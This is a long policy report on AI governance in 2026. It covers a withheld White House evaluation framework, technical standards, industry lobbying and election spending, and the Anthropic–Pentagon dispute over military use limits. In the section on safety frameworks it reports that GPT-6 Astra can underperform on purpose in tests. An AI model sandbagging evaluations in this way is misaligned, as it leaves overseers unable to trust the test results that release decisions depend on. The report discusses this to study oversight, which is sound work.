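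Accounts of who attended the August 4 briefing differ slightly. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Both accounts could be true if only a few smaller companies attended.

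Companies that were not briefed could hardly object to the framework or decide whether to join it, because they had not read it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry worries that these companies would stay out of the reviews because they had not been briefed. Officials had meanwhile told AI companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework.

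### Secrecy and the objection to it

The White House did not fully explain in public why it withheld the framework. An official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" things "to everyone" just because they were unclassified.

Governments have reasonable security grounds for keeping some details of how they test AI models secret. A hostile government that knew exactly which hacking tasks the NSA uses could learn what American testers can detect and what they miss. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to score just below the threshold. Details of where unreleased models are stored during a review, and who can access them, would help anyone trying to steal one.

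De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. She points out that export controls have combined secrecy with public rules for decades. The government published limits on encryption strength and computer hardware performance, so companies could work out their duties, but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, she proposes publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the maximum length of a review, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, an appeals process, and yearly totals of reviews and outcomes.

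A public trigger is harder to write for AI than for encryption. The length of an encryption key is an exact number, whereas a model's hacking ability depends partly on the tools its users add. De Mooy therefore treats any published number as a first screen and leaves the closer judgement to classified tests. Developers would still face some uncertainty, but far less than with no published criteria.

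The security case also doesn't justify hiding the rest of her list. A hostile government would learn little about test methods from the name of an appeals office. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, describes how an administration could let one political party use a new model before an election and refuse the other without anyone outside knowing. There is no evidence that this has happened, but published criteria for trusted partners would make it much harder.

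In September more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy would reduce public trust. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's announcement of the letter, the coalition also said that Congress needed "full access" to the framework while it considered its own AI laws. Several senators had already written to ask for details. A consultation on the published text would still be useful, since the order requires officials to maintain the secret benchmark and they will presumably have to revise the framework as models improve.

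### Technical standards

Much of the detail about how to comply with the law comes from technical standards. Private bodies write these standards, and few members of the public read them. For example, a law may require an AI system to be accurate and secure, and a standard then specifies which measurements and records are enough to comply.

In Europe, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards organisations, does most of this work. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Once the Commission accepts such a standard and lists it in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Standards for general-purpose models may come next, because the act lets developers of these models rely on the Code of Practice only until a European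 standard for them exists.

An engineer who wants to help write a European standard usually joins a committee of her country's standards organisation, which can nominate her to a European working group. The group drafts the standard by consensus. National organisations then collect comments, the group revises the text, and they vote on it. This can take years, and her employer usually pays for her time. Companies that sell AI systems have an obvious reason to pay. A hospital or a disability charity may care just as much about the result, but cannot easily spare someone for so long.

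Working groups need the knowledge of companies' engineers to write standards that can be implemented. But the engineers also make choices that look technical and are partly political. Suppose a working group has to decide how to test a recruitment system for bias. It could compare the shares of men and women the system recommends, or how often the system rejects qualified men and qualified women. A system can pass one test and fail the other. An engineer may, without intending to mislead anyone, prefer the test her company's product already passes, and her choice will affect job applicants.

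The EU helps fund groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses so that they can take part in developing European standards. These groups can comment on the standards but cannot vote. In the United States, NIST began a pilot project in 2025 to gather views from a wider range of people on early "zero drafts" of AI standards before passing the drafts to private standards bodies. This helps people who have time to read a draft but cannot serve on a committee for several years.

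Finished standards can also be hard to access, because standards organisations earn money by selling them. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about toy safety that the standards at issue formed part of EU law, and that the public interest in knowing the law justified free access to them. Free access to a finished standard helps people check compliance, but it comes too late for them to influence the wording.

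### What it takes to take part

A charity that wanted to follow all four of the Code's working groups through three rounds of drafting had to attend 12 group meetings plus the plenaries, and had only two weeks per round to submit written comments. Many civil society groups had one or two people for the whole process. Some deadlines for requesting a speaking slot fell before participants received the document they would be discussing, and the third draft arrived nearly a month late without notice. A company with a large policy team can handle an unexpected delay like that by assigning each chapter to a different person.

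Organisations with more money can spend more time on consultations and hire people with the expertise to contribute. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even people who praised the process as inclusive saw the speed of drafting and the technical knowledge required as barriers. A children's charity may know a great deal about how abusers approach teenagers but not know which test of a language model would detect the danger. If officials ask only for comments on the wording of a test, they will not learn what the charity knows about abuse.

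Smaller groups also have to decide whether to stay in a process they object to, a choice large developers seldom face. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting of the Code in protest. Others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, though they worried that their presence would make it look more widely accepted than it was. A developer that leaves can threaten not to sign, which gives the drafters a reason to invite it back.

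Longer deadlines would help, but they would also delay decisions, which matters when models improve within months. Governments could pay smaller groups for their time and send every participant the same documents on the same day without slowing anything down. Officials could also publish a table of the main proposals they received, naming who made each one and explaining in a sentence why they accepted or rejected it. Standards committees already do something similar for their own members by recording a response to each comment.

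## Lobbying, funding and the independence of advice

A public record of comments and replies would show what companies ask for in formal consultations, but companies also influence officials through the research they fund, the former officials they hire and the money they spend on elections. Some of this is a normal part of making policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), use the term "regulatory capture" only when industry influence causes a policy to go against the public interest.

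This definition is clear but hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals.

### Five routes to capture

Suppose a legislature is considering compulsory audits of frontier models, and a developer wants weaker ones. It could use any of these routes:

- **Setting the agenda.** The developer holds workshops on how to measure a model's abilities. Legislators spend months on test scores and never discuss who should pay if a model does damage.
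- **Direct lobbying.** Its lobbyists meet legislators' staff and hand them a draft amendment.
- **Control of information.** It publishes examples of successful internal audits and keeps its near misses confidential.
- **Funding research.** It pays for a university centre run by scholars who already prefer voluntary audits. They don't change their views, but legislators hear from them more often.
- **Movement of staff.** It hires the aide who drafted the bill, who knows which legislators have doubts. Other aides may go easy on a company they hope to join.

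One congressional insider told Wei and colleagues that companies, like the military, like to argue about technical details because they have more of the statistics. Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

### What researchers have found

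Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and people from ten civil society organisations, four of them in Europe. Experts named agenda-setting as an important route of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, influence through academia in 10, control of information in 9, and donations and gifts in only 4.

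Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to shut out competitors, as Andrew Ng accused large developers of doing in 2023. Most did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

Interviews can reveal private meetings and favours that no public record contains, but not how often they happen or whether they change a law. The interviewers showed each expert a list of possible routes of influence, which may have prompted some answers, and they invited nobody who worked at the time for a developer of general-purpose models. The counts are from early 2024, before large sums of AI money went into American elections, so donations would probably rank higher today.

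In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news articles about major AI events to identify 249 instances of what they consider capture. The most common argument they found was that regulation stifles innovation. They call the problem an emergency, but their categories include companies' disputed readings of copyright and labour law, which need not involve influencing a regulator. News articles also over-represent whatever journalists notice, which is a problem for the incident databases too. The study is better evidence of which arguments and tactics companies use than of how often these succeed.

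### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company.

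The newer companies are narrowing the gap with Google and Microsoft in lobbying spending. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million. Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million, much the same as in earlier years, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

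Companies declare their annual lobbying budgets in Brussels. The campaign group LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) reports that the 23 biggest technology spenders together declare €73 million a year, 58% more than in 2020. Meta declares more than €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Spending across the whole digital industry, including smaller spenders, reached €151 million in 2025, up from €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Kitson's *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the American companies that meet the European Commission most often.

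These companies stand to gain much from the Digital Omnibus, a package of cuts to EU digital rules, including the AI Act, that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. LobbyControl counted 138 participants at five workshops the Commission held while drafting it, including 114 companies and only nine civil society organisations. Workshops on the burden of compliance naturally attract companies that have to comply, but the people these rules protect also have something to lose from the cuts, and they had few representatives there.

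Spending is a poor measure of influence. Companies often lobby hardest when they expect to lose, and some of the money in these totals supports regulation. US lobbying reports also leave out most advertising and grants to think tanks, while the EU register relies on companies' own estimates. LobbyControl found at least 16 large entries in the EU register that looked implausibly high.

### The midterm elections of 2026

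Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs are groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million |
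| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in June. The result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

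In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the whole election. Most Republicans backed by either AI super PAC network in the closest races lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

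Both networks did most of their spending on competitive races in the primaries. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that, by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Money for a candidate who is certain to win can't change the result, but it may buy goodwill with a future member of Congress.

The money may still have affected policy despite the losses. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that opponents may spend $8 million against her. But the fight also drew attention to the issue, as Bores told The Intercept.

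Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the group not spend the money on elections. The donation may still free other donors' money for campaigning.

OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future is disputed. OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity and that it did not direct the Leading the Future network. But OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had advised on setting up the network. The head of Build American AI, a non-profit in the network, told a reporter in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied this. Outsiders can't check the claim because Build American AI does not have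 to name its donors.

Not all of OpenAI's staff agreed with Brockman. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates, according to a magazine article reproduced by the Center for Political Accountability (2026).

### What companies ask for and what they support

On June 3, 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal system for governing frontier AI in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The government would have to test the most capable models before release, but regulators could not stop a company from releasing a model, even one that failed the tests, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Lehane (2026) explained in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that OpenAI also wanted independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower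 protections.

In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. In 2025, it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. In 2026, it supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, then withdrew its support and endorsed SB 315, a stronger Illinois bill with independent audits.

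In September OpenAI called for compulsory national rules and endorsed four California bills, two of them on independent auditors and assessors. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously supported some of the bills and said it had reconsidered because AI capabilities had recently jumped. Pressure from staff may also have contributed to the change. Transformer reports that employees had earlier raised concerns with the company's global affairs team about some of its policy actions.

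OpenAI endorsed all four bills after the legislature had passed them, so the company took little risk. Its support for SB 315 is better evidence of a real change, because it came before that bill passed. The best test would be whether OpenAI supports a federal bill that lets regulators block a release, such as Senator Schiff's.

Anthropic has been more consistent in asking for regulation, but it also bargained over SB 1047. It offered support only if legislators dropped a proposed state agency and the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After they made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. Anthropic argued that detailed rules written so early might not work, and that companies would find better precautions if they were liable for disasters. This argument is reasonable, but a government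 needs the power to act before harm occurs if it is to make use of an early warning.

Meta openly opposes much of this regulation. It told Ireland's government that the Digital Omnibus "falls significantly short" and asked for a pause on new digital laws, according to LobbyControl. It has also lobbied less openly, coordinating a 2024 open letter under the name "EU needs AI" that was presented as the voice of European business. LobbyControl found that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received its money or were close partners.

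A company can sincerely want rules and still prefer particular ones for commercial reasons. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors bear the same costs. Lehane answers that the rules should apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems, not to start-ups.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

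In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI demanded documents from at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. Musk had sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a more conventional business.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home one evening. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was campaigning for SB 53 at the time. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said that OpenAI had asked for records of his conversations with journalists and congressional offices about the company's restructuring.

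OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief on Musk's side, and that subpoenas are routine in such cases. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk did not fund them. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

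Kwon's explanation justifies asking Encode about Musk and his money, but it is a much weaker justification for requesting messages about SB 53, a bill unrelated to the restructuring. Whatever OpenAI intended, other small groups may now hesitate to criticise it, because answering a subpoena costs a group with a handful of staff far more than sending one costs a company of OpenAI's size.

### Who pays for independent advice

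University researchers often need companies' money, and those who study large models also need computing power that few universities can afford. Several people interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that this dependence steers research towards questions that companies find useful. A company can have this effect by choosing whom to support, without dictating anyone's conclusions.

Safety organisations depend heavily on a few philanthropists. One of the largest funders is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. The funder's former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and had given more than $15 million that year to RAND,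 a research institute. Kevin Wei was a RAND fellow when he led the study of capture.

None of this shows that the fellows or researchers gave biased advice. But a legislator who hears the same warning from a think tank, a university centre and her own adviser should check whether all three share a funder. If they do, their warnings may count for less than three independent opinions.

Governments also rely on companies to supply computing power for research. When the US National Science Foundation set up a pilot programme in 2024 to give researchers computing power, Nvidia promised $30 million in technology and support, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. Anthropic's promises after the Fable dispute included computing power for joint research.

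Staff move between AI developers and the government institutes that test their models, and a tester who may want a job at a developer has a reason not to offend it. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly led the US AI Safety Institute when it signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and joined Anthropic the following year. There is no evidence that either acted improperly, and both institutes needed people who understood the companies.

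### The case for listening to industry

Few people outside the companies know how frontier models work in practice, and rules that ignore this knowledge can fail. The June export order on Fable, for example, cut off American defenders as well as foreigners, because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality.

Excluding AI companies would also let other interest groups lobby without opposition from those companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry may all try to use an AI regulator to protect themselves from competition. A medical association that asks for limits on AI diagnosis may be worried about patients, its members' incomes or both.

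These reasons justify consulting developers, but not relying on them alone. An official can ask a company which test is feasible and then ask someone else whether it is the right test.

### Reducing the dependence

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger rules on revealing the sources of election money, and LobbyControl wants penalties for false entries in the EU register. Both would help, but most of the influence that experts described to Wei and colleagues would remain hidden. American lobbying reports name the bills a company lobbied on, but not which side it took or what changes it wanted. If legislators published the amendments that companies sent them, voters could compare those amendments with the companies' public statements. Safety groups and universities should also disclose their funders.

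*Cooling-off periods* stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues for a time. Former US senators must wait two years, and former House members and senior congressional staff must wait one year. The ban covers contact with former colleagues but not behind-the-scenes advice, so a former aide can still help plan a company's lobbying campaign. A long ban on working for any developer would prevent this, but it could also discourage engineers from joining government. A narrower rule could bar government testers from working for a company whose models they had recently assessed.

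Public funding could let civil society groups hire technical staff without depending on companies or a few wealthy donors. The groups would then depend on the government, which might stop funding a group that embarrassed it. Multi-year grants from an independent body would reduce that risk.

Technical staff inside government would probably help most, because agenda-setting and control of information work best on officials who can't tell what is missing. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. A congressional interviewee told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be because the experts catch unworkable ideas or because they share the industry's assumptions, so it matters who pays them. The government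 would also have to offer salaries that compete with those at some of the world's richest companies.

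## Private decisions about who may use AI and for what

AI companies already decide who gets each model and what customers may do with it, while legislators and lobbyists argue over new laws. The companies set these rules through product launches, contracts and account terms, often without consulting anyone outside the company. In 2026 the US Defense Department punished Anthropic for keeping two such rules, and the dispute was still in court that November.

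### How companies limit use

A developer first decides whether to publish a model's weights. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. If the developer keeps the weights private, most customers must send their requests to computers that the developer or a cloud partner runs. The developer can then watch for misuse and close accounts.

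A developer can also release a closed model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos through Project Glasswing, and vet the customers at each stage. Vetting can continue after launch. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by firms from China and certain other countries, wherever those companies are based. A determined buyer can get around such a rule by hiding its ownership.

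A usage policy lists what customers may not do. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes two other protections that Anthropic uses to support its policy. It trains Claude to behave as intended, and it runs safeguards that detect harmful requests and sometimes block them. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has weaker safeguards, which record a risk score for each request but can't block any. Anthropic can't see the scores. Its limits on military use were therefore only promises in a contract, and it could not enforce them technically or check whether they were kept.

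Cloud suppliers can cut off a customer even if they didn't build the software it runs. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft staff were already protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military. In September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services because the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

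### From a test result to a release decision

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which states in advance what test results would make the company add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It defines two levels of danger for each, "High" and "Critical". The decision is meant to go like this:

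1. Staff test the model and compare its abilities with the definitions.
2. If the model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, when a thief or the company's own tests could already cause harm.
3. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on the model's abilities and safeguards, and recommends what to do.
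4. OpenAI's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision.

In 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for hacking in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI slowed the release, citing those abilities, and then launched the model. If the company followed its framework, its leaders must have judged the safeguards sufficient, but the framework sets no number that outsiders could use to check that judgment. The framework also depends on accurate test results, which nobody can assume when a model can underperform on purpose, as Astra can.

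A framework still makes it harder for a company to ignore a bad result, because its staff and critics know what it promised. But the company writes the definitions, runs the tests and judges its own safeguards, so whether it keeps the promise depends on how much it is willing to lose in sales.

### The two military uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its public ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. But they banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,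 in which a weapon can select and kill people without a human decision.

That autumn, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

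On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. When he met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive military contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to the military and the other treats it as essential.

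Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Defense Department and other agencies that relied on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on civilian work. He made the formal designation on March 3, under two laws.

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also objected to terms stricter than the law, to Anthropic's "hostile" dealings with the press, and to what he called its demand for an approval role in operations. By his later account, Anthropic said in a December meeting that officials would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

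The department's best argument is that a commander might have to phone a supplier for an exception during an attack, which no commander wants to do. Its fear of sabotage has much less support. The government did not dispute in court that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

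### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one of them in March, and on August 27 she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

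In April the federal appeals court in Washington, which handled the other designation, refused to suspend it while the case continued, citing an active military conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of an "overly constrained" model shutting down and causing an operation to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

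The decision depended partly on whether a supplier needs a hostile motive to be a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority considered the company's conduct, not its motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor could count as a supply-chain risk for openly enforcing its own contract.

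The courts disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently. The law Lin applied refers to an "adversary", while the other refers to "any person". But the courts also disagreed about retaliation, which does not depend on either definition.

If the appeals ruling stands, it could discourage early warnings. A developer that tells the military its model is too unreliable for a task, and puts that limit in the contract, may risk more than one that says nothing. Anthropic made a similar point on October 13, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would agree to rehear it.

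By early December there was no public sign of a decision, and the Pentagon had already stopped using Claude. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that 90% of classified AI work had moved to other models. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), which carries a BBC report, confirmed in early October, more than five weeks after the president's deadline, that the department had stopped using Claude. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact. Palantir has an interest in saying so, because it is a major Pentagon supplier and runs one of the main systems that had used Claude.

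### What other developers accepted

xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems before Anthropic's deadline passed. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI's account of the deal, accepts all lawful purposes but lists mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons among the company's "red lines". OpenAI planned to enforce these partly by running the models on cloud servers, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff.

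The published contract language forbids the AI to direct weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted a ban that applied regardless of policy. OpenAI argued that its contract fixed the rules as they stood at signing, so a later secretary could not loosen them for its models. That protects against later changes if a court would enforce it, but the rules in force at signing do not prohibit autonomous weapons outright.

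Google followed in April with a classified agreement that, according to press reports, allowed any lawful government purpose and gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. The agreement described surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight as uses the models were not intended for, which is weaker than forbidding them.

### Who should set the limits

The best argument for letting a supplier decide how its AI may be used is that the supplier knows where the AI fails. If a model identifies military vehicles correctly 99% of the time, it will get about 100 out of 10,000 wrong. A person who checks each target may catch many of those errors, but an autonomous weapon could fire on all 100. A company that knows this and still sells the model for use in autonomous weapons shares responsibility for any resulting deaths.

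The law can also lag behind the technology. American agencies can buy some records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Those records were less dangerous when officials had too few analysts to combine them into a profile of each person. If a supplier refuses to help build those profiles, Congress can still authorise them and another company can still do the work.

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the military, but the public can't vote out a chief executive. Only a few companies make frontier models, so if all of them banned the same lawful use, the ban would work much like a law that no elected official had passed. A company allowed to refuse autonomous weapons might later refuse to support an ally its executives dislike. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are also vague, and the military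 can't wait for lawyers to settle their meaning during an operation.

These principles conflict less than they appear to in this dispute. The department kept its lawful powers by changing suppliers, which took about seven months. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. The government's argument would be much stronger if only one company could supply the technology, or if a supplier accepted a use and then cut off service partway through. Neither was the case here, so ending the contract would have protected the department's authority without punishing the company.

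A contract is a poor way to settle either question permanently. The department's rule on human judgment over the use of force is its own policy, which a secretary can rewrite. The EU AI Act excludes defence. Some members of Congress have called for a law on military AI, which would bind every supplier and secretary until Congress changed it.

### Pressure from employees, customers and insurers

In 2018, Google employees persuaded the company to stop helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to analyse drone video. Thousands signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But Maven continued with other suppliers, and the military later used Claude through it to analyse intelligence.

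The letters of 2026 achieved less. In February hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. Some of them also filed a brief supporting the company in the appeals case, as did trade groups, retired military officers and Catholic theologians, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic still lost. In April hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, but Google signed its agreement anyway. Staff had more influence in 2018, perhaps because Maven was a small contract and the Pentagon had not yet shown what it might do to a company that refused.

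Customers may have influenced OpenAI's Pentagon deal slightly. After the company announced the deal, users called for a boycott of ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. OpenAI kept the deal, but within days it added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, and Sam Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement. OpenAI employees and outside lawyers had also criticised the wording, so it's impossible to say how much the boycott mattered.

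Campaigners have had more success with consumer products, such as Character.AI's chatbots for minors, where companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity more than losing a government contract.

Insurers could influence many more companies, because a business that can't insure a use of AI may decide against it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A hospital whose policy contains such an exclusion has a reason to demand better evidence of safety from its AI supplier or to buy separate cover. So far there is little public evidence that insurers have changed what a frontier developer releases.

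### How long private restraint lasts

Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was testing models from Anthropic's direct competitors OpenAI, Google and xAI as possible replacements for Claude. One company's refusal can delay a use, raise its cost and draw attention to it, but it prevents the use only if every capable rival also refuses.

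Companies also change their own rules. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policy in January 2024. Google dropped its 2018 promise on weapons in February 2025. Anthropic had pledged to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It gave up that pledge in February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum, and argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would be in the lead. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly announces the change. Each change may be reasonable, but together they let the least careful leading developer lower the standard for the rest.

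When a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot vet the people who use the model or cut them off by closing their accounts. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on one of them.

The gap between open and closed models therefore limits how long a company can keep an ability from unvetted people. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) measured the gap in hacking. Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) to calculate that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Withholding an ordinary advance thus probably delays unvetted people's access to it by three to seven months.

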